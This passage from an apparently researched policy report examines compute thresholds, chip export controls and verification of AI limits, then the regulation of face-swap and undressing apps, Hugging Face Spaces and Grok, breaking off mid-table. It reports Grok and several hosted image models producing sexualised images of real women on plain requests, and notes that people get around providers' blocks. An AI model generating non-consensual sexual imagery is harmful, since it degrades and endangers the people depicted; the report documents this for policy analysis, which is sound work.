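The safety laws use compute to decide which models deserve attention.

| Law | Threshold in training operations | What it asks of developers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents | In force |
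| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Report large training runs to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26, including later fine-tuning | Report critical safety incidents; the largest developers must also publish a safety framework | Signed in September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar duties | Signed in December 2025 |

None of these laws prohibits training a model. The EU threshold creates only a presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model that falls below it. Developers count their own operations, and Ansari finds that the EU, the US and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check the count. The laws therefore depend on the honesty of a handful of large companies. This is probably less of a weakness because those companies have employees who might expose a false count and shareholders who would suffer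 from a scandal, but it would be a serious weakness against a developer that wanted to hide.

### What got through

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so analysts estimate their number from indirect evidence. They can use customs records to identify the countries through which chips travel to evade the controls. Procurement records reveal individual buyers. For example, *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reported that Chinese universities on an American blacklist had obtained Nvidia chips. Such records prove that chips get past the controls but give little information about how many.

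Data from the research firm SemiAnalysis show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, so this would be about a million H100s. Outsiders cannot easily check the figure, which comes from the firm's own data, and it may include some chips that BIS licensed. Still, it is hard to reconcile with an older judgement, which Ansari quotes, that diversion was "relatively small and insignificant".

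The best-known enforcement case concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that investigators suspect of routing Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began looking into it in 2024. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had stopped selling to the company in June 2025 and that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation. But Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) found that, as of 1 December, neither the FBI nor the Justice Department had confirmed an investigation and no charges were public. By then, two years had passed since the inquiry began, whereas most complaints about the spam shops' bank accounts worked within 30 days.

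The same tracker relays a New York Times report, based on unnamed officials, that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and cited a senior Commerce official's permission. The department says it acted "strictly by the book". Whatever happened, Nvidia is the most important chokepoint in the chain and has a financial reason not to refuse sales.

The November rule has at least affected legal business. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, AIAIAI.FYI reports. The firm expects Chinese laboratories to respond by training at home and running their finished models on chips overseas. If they do, how much harder the rule makes training will depend on how short Chinese data centres are of good chips, which in turn depends on smuggling.

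### The calculation that erodes thresholds

Efficiency gains would weaken even a perfect chip control over time. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C operations today will take C/g^t operations after t years.

Estimates of g vary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a figure of about three. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many tests of AI ability on a single scale so that they could compare models from different years, and arrived at a higher estimate of about six. For a capability that takes 10^26 operations now, the two rates give:

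| Years from now | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The capability falls below the EU line after about 15 months at the sixfold rate and about 25 months at the threefold rate. The same trend weakens the remote-access rule. The customer with just under 760 chips needs more than ten years to train the capability today, but in two years would need only about three and a half months at the sixfold rate. Chips also get cheaper by an estimated factor of 1.3 a year, so the cost of training falls faster than the number of operations.

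The table's figures are averages, and they assume that the developer knows the latest methods. Companies keep many of their methods secret, so the computing power an outsider needs probably falls more slowly than the table shows.

There is already evidence that the 10^26 threshold misses some frontier models. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He did so in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which discusses how companies might agree to slow down. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called this "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on checking compute, and added that the count includes the reinforcement learning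 that follows the main training run. A reply pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

A model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a "frontier model" under California's definition, however capable it is. This gap matters less for firms like Anthropic, because a company that has trained one larger model remains subject to the law. But the law does not cover a company whose models all stay below the threshold. The EU's lower threshold probably still covers most of these models, but it also covers many that nobody worries about.

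Developers can also deliberately stay under a threshold. They can train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller one that they sell. Fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute, so regulators would struggle to track everyone who does it. A developer can also shift compute from training to answering, which the thresholds don't count. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it reasons at length or makes many attempts. Caputo argues more broadly that both the thresholds and the chip controls rest on the assumption that bigger training runs are the main route to better models, and that reasoning models have weakened this assumption.

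### Old capabilities spread, but do new ones start at the top?

Large amounts of compute still matter even as training becomes more efficient. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better efficiency. The access effect lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, and the performance effect raises the performance that a given budget can buy. A small laboratory can now train last year's model, while the largest companies can use the same improvements to train a model better than any before it.

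The access effect can be strong. Training a model to sort images from a standard test set with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A government that had tried to restrict that ability through the price of compute could have done so for a few years at most.

If Pilz and colleagues are right, dangerous capabilities will appear first in the models of the companies that spend the most on training, which are few and easy to find. By watching those companies, a regulator can learn what others will be able to do later and have time to prepare defences or, in the worst cases, restrict the capability. The lead shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits, where improving on 99 per cent accuracy brings little benefit. It disappears when a leading company publishes its model's weights.

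Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, think that the lead shrinks anyway. They start from a standard formula for a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the effective compute, and 1.7 is a floor that more compute cannot lower. The first term shrinks as C grows, so each further tenfold increase lowers the total by less. The paper then compares someone who always spends $1,000 on training with a leader who starts at the same budget and multiplies it by about 3.6 every year. Both benefit equally from better chips and algorithms. By the formula, the gap between them is widest after a little over three years. After ten years it is less than half its peak, even though the leader is then spending several hundred thousand times as much.

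Their data support this only in part. Models that customers can rent at a fixed low price have quickly approached the best scores on general tests. The evidence on training is inconclusive, and the gap may be constant or even growing. With an older version of the formula, the peak would also come at about ten years instead of three.

The main question is whether skill at predicting text measures the abilities people fear in a model. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the convergence to models approaching the limit of what they can learn from human writing, and they are unsure whether it would hold for models that learn by reinforcement or from data they generate themselves. Kaplan notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. Because that stage has become so important, the argument for convergence looks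 weaker now than when Gundlach and colleagues made it. Neither side doubts that last year's abilities become cheap, but large companies may keep a lead in the skills that matter for cyberattacks or weapons.

### Cloud companies and chips as inspectors

Compute would be easier to control if someone could see how people use it, and cloud companies are the obvious candidates. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) compares them with banks, which must identify their customers, keep records and block suspicious payments. From billing and hardware data, a cloud company can probably tell whether a customer is training a large model, and how many operations the training has used, without reading anything private. It cannot see what data the customer trains on, or whether the customer ran a safety test, unless it looks at the code.

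The approach has two gaps. Some of the largest AI companies own their data centres, so the supplier and the customer are the same firm. Customers can also avoid monitoring by moving to a country with less of it, which is why Heim and colleagues think the scheme depends on many governments adopting it. The US required cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report their large training runs, under the executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

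Other proposals put the inspector in the chip. Ansari rated 20 such checks by how close they are to working. Some of them, with the weaknesses that matter most here:

| Check | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage records | Available now | Miss companies that own their chips |
| Software that recognises AI training | Available now if customers cooperate | Nobody has tested it properly on customers who disguise their work |
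| Visits by inspectors | Available now | Take many staff and cannot be continuous |
| Locating a chip by how fast it replies to a signal | Near-term | A determined owner might fake the reply |
| A counter of operations inside the chip | Needs research | No working prototype |
| A remote off-switch inside the chip | Needs research | Other states would resist American control of it |
| Several governments jointly approving each training run | Speculative | No prototype |

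Locating chips looks like the best value. A server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. One estimate puts the cost of setting up and running a few dozen servers around the world below $1 million over several years. If a chip sold to Singapore could no longer prove it was near Singapore, BIS would have had a reason to ask questions long before an investigation on the scale of the one into Megaspeed.

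A counter inside the chip would do far more, because it could directly check whether training crosses the thresholds. Chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and replacing enough old chips would take about four more years. By then efficiency gains will have moved the thresholds a long way, and Ansari worries that chip manufacturing may no longer be so concentrated.

Checks on the use of finished models appear to be further along. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari finds that companies sell the technical basis for 15 of 20 such checks, but that none of the 20 is adequate when the operator is a capable state. Fine-tuning also removes the safeguards built into a model. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, though a second rater who scored seven of the checks agreed exactly on five and was more cautious about the other two.

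A more basic objection is that no check can verify limits on AI the way inspectors verify limits on nuclear material, because the same chips can serve customers in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon. A government that signed a limit would have strong reasons to cheat and little fear of being caught, and it would give up benefits in medicine and industry that its voters want.

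The objection applies strongly to rival states, but less to companies that have agreed to an audit. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log the purpose and duration of every job on their chips and publish audited shares of compute for research, customer service and other uses. They concede that the basic version could not reliably verify a slowdown, because companies would have a strong incentive to mislabel research as something else. With further measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent, even under heavy pressure to cheat. That would be accurate enough to notice a company cutting research from 66 to 20 per cent of its compute, as in their example, but nobody has yet tested the method on a company that was trying to cheat.

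### How much time a control buys

The efficiency formula also gives a rough estimate of how long chip controls delay a country. Suppose the controls leave it with a tenth of the leaders' compute, and its laboratories know the same methods. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the country reaches any given capability about 15 months after the leaders. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the delay is about 25 months. Cutting the country's compute to a hundredth of the leaders' only doubles the delay. Smuggled and rented chips shorten the delay, but only large quantities matter much. Even doubling the country's compute this way gains it only about five months at the sixfold rate.

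The controls determine who reaches the frontier first and by how many months, but not who eventually gets the capability. The prediction that frontier training is "largely controllable" holds for the training itself, since a government can find the few companies that do it and impose duties on those within its reach. It fails for the abilities that the training produces, which become available to smaller laboratories within a few years regardless of the law.

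Whether a delay of a year or two is worthwhile depends on the harm. It could be very valuable against cyberattacks, where defenders can use the head start. Against a lethal pathogen, it helps only if governments spend the time preparing defences. The delay also disappears if any company with the capability publishes its model's weights. Chinese laboratories regularly publish theirs, and no chip rule prevents that.

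## Face-swap and undressing apps

Models good enough to make fake nude pictures have been public for years, so chip controls cannot stop their use. Regulators can still target the websites and apps that sell the capability, and the larger companies that supply them with adverts, servers and payments. Prosecutors, campaigners and legislators have put pressure on nearly all of these since 2024, so there is now some evidence about which ones respond to pressure.

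### How the software works

The early deepfakes were face swaps. They were made with a program in which an encoder reduces a picture of a face to a short list of numbers recording things like expression, head angle and lighting, and a decoder rebuilds a face from those numbers. The user trains one encoder on pictures of two people, and a separate decoder for each person. Encoding a frame of the first person and decoding it with the second person's decoder gives the second person's face with the first person's expression. Training took hundreds or thousands of pictures of the victim and many hours on a gaming graphics card, which is one reason the early victims were mostly actresses and other women with a lot of footage online. Later programs need no training on the victim. They use a face-recognition network to extract a description of the face from a single photo, and a general model puts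 that face onto another body.

Undressing apps mostly use image-editing models, which can also do things like remove a lamp post from a holiday photo. Developers train these models by adding random noise to millions of captioned pictures and teaching a network to remove it, using the captions as a guide. The trained network can turn pure noise into a new picture that fits a description, or redraw part of an existing photo. An undressing app uses it to replace the victim's clothes with a body invented from those in the training pictures, so the result doesn't show her actual body. The image can still harm her because people who see it will recognise her face.

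Face-swap and undressing apps don't need much compute. Stability AI and its academic partners published the weights of the image model Stable Diffusion in August 2022, and its developers reported that training took about 150,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. If the chips sustained 40 per cent of their top speed, that is about 7 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the 10^26 threshold in the American safety laws. The finished model can make a picture in seconds on a home graphics card.

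Face-swapping and undressing software became public in stages. Late in 2017 a Reddit user calling himself "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos with famous women's faces, and software for making them soon circulated among his followers. Reddit closed the forum in February 2018, but by then free face-swapping programs were on public code-sharing sites. In 2019 a programmer sold DeepNude, an app that turned photos of women into fake nudes. He withdrew it within days of the first press reports, but copies kept circulating. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, dates the biggest change to 2023, when general-purpose models let anyone with an internet connection make fake sexual images of any woman from one photo. That year girls in at least nine countries learned that male classmates had made such images of them.

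### Consent leaves no trace in the picture

Most face-swapping is harmless. Film studios use it to make an actor younger or to put a star's face on a stunt double, and satirists use it on politicians. Some adults make sexual pictures of themselves, or of a performer who has agreed to it. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an audit for the European non-profit AI Forensics, explicitly does not object to AI-made erotica as such.

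The abusive cases differ in that the person shown did not consent. Ding et al. (2026) treat it as abuse to create such a picture, spread it or threaten to do either, and describe victims who withdraw from online life for fear of harassment.

An image file doesn't record whether the person shown agreed to the edit. If a performer and a stalker each request a nude version of the same portrait of the performer, the requests are identical and the results differ only by chance. A filter can detect nudity, and a good one can estimate age, but any agreement would be in a contract or conversation that the filter can't see. The site can ask the person who uploads the photo, but an uploader without consent has a reason to lie.

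A rule can therefore forbid realistic nudes of real people altogether, even though some people want them made, or it can require the provider to get proof of consent from the person depicted. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a Berlin organisation that studies automated systems, asked EU lawmakers to make a consent request mandatory whenever a system depicts a real person. Undressing sites are easier to target because they advertise that they will undress anyone. Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, reported that a group of internet safety organisations had called for a complete ban on them. One member, Thorn, seldom asks for bans on a technology because they involve trade-offs, but it saw no trade-offs in this case.

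### The businesses behind an undressing site

The ten leading sites that Indicator tracked had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4 per cent more than six months earlier. A year later the ten most-visited sites had more than 38 million, according to traffic estimates Mantzarlis used. The two lists may contain different sites, so the market may not have grown almost fourfold, but the figures make it unlikely that it shrank. A survey for UNICEF suggests that 1.2 million children in 11 countries have been targets of such pictures.

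Indicator found that the operators sell monthly subscriptions, or coins that customers exchange for pictures. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, describes sites that give away the first few pictures in return for an email address. A customer who loses one site can therefore switch to another within minutes, whereas the spam shops' operators waited days or weeks for a new merchant account.

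#### Adverts and search

Operators need new users to find them, so many buy adverts. Meta sued the maker of one undressing app after more than 8,000 adverts for it appeared on Facebook and Instagram within two weeks. Indicator nevertheless counted at least 9,156 adverts for 11 such tools on Meta's platforms in the autumn of 2025, and more than 25,000 over the year. In September 2026 San Francisco's city attorney, Chiu (2026), wrote to Meta about adverts connected with AI-made child abuse material, pointing out that American law requires companies to report apparent child-exploitation offences once they know of them. Meta was still running adverts for one undressing platform in December.

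YouTube and X directed over 5.7 million users to undressing apps between December 2025 and March 2026, according to Institute for Strategic Dialogue research summarised in the OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026). That is about 1.4 million users a month, equivalent to 4 to 14 per cent of the 10 to 38 million monthly visits to the leading sites, though the comparison is loose because one user can make many visits. Even if both platforms had blocked all these referrals, most visitors would probably still have reached the sites.

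#### App stores

App stores look like a much better chokepoint. Every ordinary iPhone app has to go through Apple's store, and Apple and Google can remove an app and close its developer's account on their own. But they also process the payments and keep a share, so they lose money when they remove an app. In May 2026, EPIC, an American privacy organisation, joined 55 civil society groups in asking state attorneys general to sue both companies (EPIC, 2026).

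TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026) describes the strongest pressure so far. On 16 July 2026 Chiu demanded that Apple remove eight apps and Google five. He also wanted the companies to stop processing the developers' payments and to check regularly for replacement apps. He accused them of "aiding and abetting" the sale of illegal deepfake pornography, gave them 28 days to explain how they would comply, and threatened civil penalties of at least $25,000 per violation.

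Google removed all five and said it had suspended hundreds of apps with undressing features. Apple removed three, began closing their developers' accounts, and told four other developers to fix their apps or have them removed from the store. Both companies acted unusually quickly for this field, and the city only had to send letters.

But the 13 apps were a small part of the supply. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, had searched the two stores and found around 100 apps that could make nudes, with an estimated 480 million downloads and $120 million in revenue. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown found 420 face-swap apps and tested 155. In 70 per cent of those tested, they could put a face onto a nude body without meeting any technical safeguard. If that rate holds for all 420, the stores contained nearly 300 such apps.

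None of the apps in the Cornell and Georgetown study openly advertised itself as an undressing app, just as the spam pharmacies told their banks that they sold cosmetics. The "yes" that undressing apps get for distinguishability, based on their front pages, is therefore too generous for the app stores. Reviewers will miss these apps if they read only the descriptions, but can identify them by trying each app with a test picture. A university team managed to run 155 tests, so Apple and Google have the resources to test every face-swap app they carry.

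#### Login, hosting and domains

In late 2025, five of the ten sites Indicator examined used Cloudflare, and six let visitors sign in with a Google account. A year later, Mantzarlis found the leading sites still relying on both companies. Neither company would need to inspect anyone's photos to identify these sites. Losing Google sign-in would hardly hurt a site that accepts any email address, but losing Cloudflare's protection from attacks might, if the replacement were worse.

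The clearest success on the hosting side is the closure in May 2025 of MrDeepFakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfake videos since 2018. Its operators posted a notice that a critical service provider had withdrawn permanently, that they had lost data and that they would not relaunch. The provider's withdrawal apparently closed the site after years of public anger had failed to. But MrDeepFakes was mainly a place to publish and trade videos. Indicator counts its closure as progress against the spread of fakes but says that making them is as easy as ever.

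In June 2026 the US Justice Department also seized the domains of two websites that it accused of publishing hundreds of thousands of deepfake nudes of famous women. These sites, too, were publishers. Over half of the seized booter sites came back, and if the operators of these two sites respond in the same way, the seizure will have done little more than reduce their traffic.

#### Payment

Civitai is a large platform where people share small add-on files that adapt an image model to a particular style, object or person. Payment processors forced it to ban files that recreate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* then reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned files to Hugging Face, the leading site for sharing AI models. The files were still up more than a week after that report, according to Transformer's *Why is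 Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

Civitai met the payment firms' demands, since it had a large lawful business to protect and could comply without closing. An operator who sells only undressing cannot comply without closing and will look for another payment firm. The aftermath also shows a limit that the spam research could not have revealed. A shop that loses its bank has to persuade another to take it on, but anyone who kept a copy of a deleted file can upload it elsewhere the same afternoon. Nobody can work out the displacement rate without a count of the files Civitai removed, but the 5,000 are enough to supply anyone looking for a well-known woman.

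### Suing the operators and punishing the users

San Francisco had first targeted the sites themselves, when Chiu sued the operators of 16 of them in August 2024. The sites had drawn more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year (Los Angeles Times, *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit*, 2024). Some were based in Estonia, Serbia and the United Kingdom (Fortune, 2024).

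In June 2025 the San Francisco City Attorney announced that ten sites were offline or inaccessible in California, and that a first settlement permanently barred one company from running such sites. By February 2026, when Mantzarlis interviewed Chiu, the city had served eight defendants and settled with two. It expected default judgments against at least three more for failing to appear, and was still trying to serve another. Eleven sites had closed, "at least in California," Chiu said.

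That is a real result for a city government, and it took 18 months. Its effect may be mostly local, since an operator abroad can satisfy the city by blocking visitors from California and continue to operate everywhere else. A default judgment against a company with no assets in the United States may never yield any money. Chiu openly acknowledged the limits of his powers and asked technology companies that help this trade to do more.

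Individual victims can seldom bring such a case, because the pictures carry no mark of the site that made them. The person who ordered a picture can be easier to find, at least when he is a classmate. In the summer of 2024, a juvenile court in southern Spain sentenced 15 schoolboys to a year of probation over fake nudes of local girls that had upset their town nearly a year earlier. The boys were presumably easy to identify because the pictures had spread among people who knew one another. The tool they had used was still open to anyone when Fortune reported the sentences.

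### What the EU ban forbids

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to the AI Act in July 2026. The ban covers any AI system that generates or manipulates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A parallel clause addresses child sexual abuse material.

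The ban covers only realistic depictions, so cartoons and physically impossible bodies fall outside it. The depiction must also show intimate parts or sexual activity, so a fake photo of a colleague in a bikini is not covered, even if she objects. Changing the background of an existing nude is also allowed, since the edit exposes nothing new.

The ban applies to providers, meaning those who develop a system or offer it under their own name, if the system is intended to make such material. It also applies if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result that needs no significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A general photo editor can therefore stay on the market if its maker has adequate safeguards. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, mention cleaning the training data, training the model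 to refuse, filtering requests and results, and watching for abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Köver notes that OpenAI and Google already block such requests, though people have found ways around the blocks.

The provider of a site built for making nudes of real people should also have a reliable way to collect the depicted person's consent and to prove it afterwards. This is a sensible approach because the image itself doesn't show whether the person consented, so an inspector needs a record to ask for.

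The ban on use applies only to a "deployer" who uses a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, and the 2026 amendments did not change it. So the ban probably does not cover a pupil who uses an app at home to undress a classmate in a photo, and his case falls to ordinary criminal law. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise making sexually explicit fakes and then making them available to the public, but this requirement does not cover a pupil who keeps the images to himself.

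#### Modified open models

Open-weight models were difficult for the drafters to regulate. AlgorithmWatch had warned them that holding developers liable for every conceivable misuse by others would stifle research and leave the market to the large companies that already dominate it. According to Köver, anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, becomes responsible for the result as if it were a new system. The European Union also expects less of the original developer after an open-source release, because what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the developer distributed the model.

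Holding whoever modifies a model liable seems fair to developers, but it moves liability from a few identifiable companies to anyone with a graphics card. Regulators can still target an undressing site that runs a modified model, because it has a domain name and customers. A hobbyist who strips the safeguards from a model and posts it anonymously is legally responsible but very hard to find.

#### Fines and enforcers

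For most companies, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized ones, as Jarovsky points out, it is whichever is lower. An operator with a turnover of €2 million a year therefore risks at most €140,000. That is not much of a deterrent if the business is profitable, so the authorities' power to order a system off the market matters more.

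National authorities do most of the enforcement. In Germany this is the job of the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator. Köver reports that it has received more than 40 new posts for its duties. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, handles systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems built into very large platforms or search engines. A typical undressing site runs on another company's model, so a national authority is responsible for it, perhaps one in a small country that has only recently set up an office for AI. Anyone may complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

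The Commission sent its requests for information to the app stores, Google Search and Meta under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* describes app stores as often the main route to these apps and search engines as another. The Commission asked whether the companies had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and what they did to stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. Unlike the sites, all of these companies are within the Commission's reach and have a great deal to lose.

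### The first day

Mantzarlis and Shultz found nine of the ten leading sites still open on 2 December and tested how all ten handle a photo. The sites offer to remove the clothes from people in uploaded photos, and many also turn a photo into an explicit video, with a menu of acts and poses. About one in six of the sites' visits in October came from the EU.

The two reporters uploaded a photorealistic AI-generated picture to avoid undressing a real person. None of the ten sites rejected it because of its content. Eight started undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The operators' main effort to comply with the law was a checkbox or pop-up warning in which the user confirms that the person in the photo has agreed. This is unlikely to be enough under the recitals, because the user's confirmation is not consent from the person in the photo.

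Mantzarlis and Shultz acknowledge a gap in the test. The woman in their picture does not exist, and the ban protects only identifiable people, so no site broke the law by undressing her. A site could conceivably refuse photos of real people and accept invented ones, though nothing suggests that any does. Using a volunteer's photo would not solve the problem, because her agreement would make the result consensual. Mantzarlis and Shultz conclude that regulators need either full access to how the sites process photos or legal permission to test them with real photos that people donate for the purpose.

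A first-day audit also cannot show how users respond. The traffic figures are from October, before the ban. The count of reachable sites comes from two of 27 member states and covers only websites, while the Commission thinks that many users come through app stores. Reachable sites may later lose their payment firms, and sites that have gone offline may return under other names. A repeat audit should cover the ten sites that lead the market at that time, because checking the same ten again would miss customers who had moved elsewhere.

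### The host of the models

The strongest doubt about the ban concerns Hugging Face, a company that hosts over 2.9 million AI models and is not an undressing site. Visitors can try models for free in the browser, on web pages called "Spaces". Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual content made without explicit consent.

Bouchaud and Semenzin checked how far those rules are enforced. On 25 June 2026 they collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3 per cent contained any check on the finished picture, and none checked what the user typed or uploaded. These figures cover only safeguards that a Space's author had added to the code, not refusals by the model itself. They therefore also tested the nine models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces, a small sample but the tools a newcomer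 sees first. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a woman and a single plain request to undress her, and seven did it.

The team then set up its own image-editing Spaces, which returned only an error message, and logged the requests. In a week it collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. Of these, 73 per cent were sexual, and 83 per cent of the sexual ones, about 650 requests, sought to undress or sexualise the person in the photo. Women were the targets in 95 per cent of those 650, and 6.7 per cent of the sexual requests concerned a minor. Only 3.6 per cent of all requests involved a recognisable person, so celebrities are a small part of the problem.

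Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73 per cent a lower bound, because they had not advertised the Spaces for adult use. But it could be too high, because people who got an error message may have reworded the request and tried again, and each new wording counted as another request. An AI model also classified the requests, with human checks on a sample. Still, 73 per cent would have to be a very large overestimate for misuse of image-editing Spaces to be only occasional.

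The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* concludes that the ban targets the wrong thing, because it is aimed at apps with a name and a download page. When one disappears, the capability is still on Hugging Face for the next operator. The defence of Hugging Face is that it is a repository that neither builds these tools nor sells them for this purpose, and that a rule holding it responsible would also have to hold every code-sharing site and cloud company responsible.

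The wording of the ban is broader than the criticism suggests. The clause on foreseeable results does not depend on names or download pages, and it seems to cover a Space that undresses a photo on one plain request. Whoever published the Space would then be liable, but that person may be anonymous and live anywhere. It is much less clear whether Hugging Face is also a provider because it runs the Space on its own machines, or whether a file of weights alone counts as an AI system. The Commission's draft guidelines, open for comment until 8 January 2027, are the natural place to settle both questions.

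The defence is stronger for the model files than for the Spaces. A company that stores 2.9 million models cannot be expected to know what each can do, but with a Space it also supplies the computing power and shows the result to the visitor. It could also test the Spaces. AI Forensics' web page *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype from August 2026 that automatically tries Spaces and flags those that can produce such pictures. Two days after the audit appeared, the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress confronted Hugging Face with the audit's findings in a letter.

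### How much use the measures can remove

Some of these measures can be used in the reduction formula. Nobody has published user numbers for each app or site, so the table treats them all as equally popular. Each row starts with the number of apps or sites removed out of the number known, and the columns show how far use would fall at three displacement rates.

| Measure | Removed | Nobody switches | Half switch | Nine in ten switch |
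|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's letters to the app stores | 8 of about 100 apps | 8% | 4% | 0.8% |
| EU ban, first day | 1 of 10 sites | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| San Francisco's lawsuit, within California | 11 of 16 sites | 69% | 34% | 7% |

The last column is probably closest to the truth. Switching takes a user an email address and a minute, and in every row there were other suppliers to switch to. The app-store row may understate the effect if Chiu picked the apps with the most users, since it assumes all apps are equally popular. It also leaves out the hundreds of apps Google removed itself. Still, the lawsuit is the only measure that could have cut use substantially by itself, and only if few Californians moved to sites outside the original 16.

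As with pirated software, displacement should fall if many suppliers disappear at once. This would mean the app stores testing every face-swap app, Google and Cloudflare dropping the sites, payment firms refusing them, and Hugging Face screening its Spaces, all within the same few months. None of this requires new technology, and the companies involved are few and mostly American. People who can run a downloaded model at home would remain. Bouchaud and Semenzin think that most generation now happens on hosted services, so that group may be fairly small for now, though it surely includes some of the most determined abusers.

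Contrary to intuition (B), public weights have not put this capability beyond control. They limit how far control can reduce its use, but most current use still seems to be within reach. Intuition (C), that a few intermediaries are enough, has not held up well either. Apple and Google acted within days on the apps named in a letter, but had left dozens of others in their stores. The prediction was that casual use would fall and determined use would not, but so far the traffic figures show no fall in either.

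The EU ban will at least be easier to assess than most rules of this kind, because it covers only part of the market. The same sites drew roughly 32 million visits from outside the EU in October. If the EU's one-in-six share of visits drops over the next year while visits elsewhere hold steady, the ban is the likely cause, unless Europeans have started connecting through servers abroad. If visits fall both inside and outside the EU, the likely cause is the app stores, the payment firms or a change in fashion.

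## Sexual deepfakes made with Grok

Closing undressing sites one by one achieves little because their users can easily switch to others. In the winter of 2025–26, one large company supplied the same capability through Grok, the chatbot on X. If having one reachable provider makes a capability controllable, regulation should have worked in this case, which was also the prediction based on the six properties.

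### How the images spread

X users can mention Grok's account in a reply to any post, and Grok answers publicly in the same thread. TechSpot reports that xAI gave Grok a "spicy mode" for sexual content in August 2025. Image editing became available to all users in December, according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). A user could then reply to a stranger's holiday photo and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result under her photo.

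Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, explain that making a sexual fake used to require finding a tool, getting a photo, generating the picture in private and publishing it elsewhere, but on X one public reply did all of that. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Almost all were replies, nearly always under somebody else's post, and at least a quarter asked for an image.

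Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days it posted more than 4.4 million, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. They also report a separate count by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports another by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh.

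| Count | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
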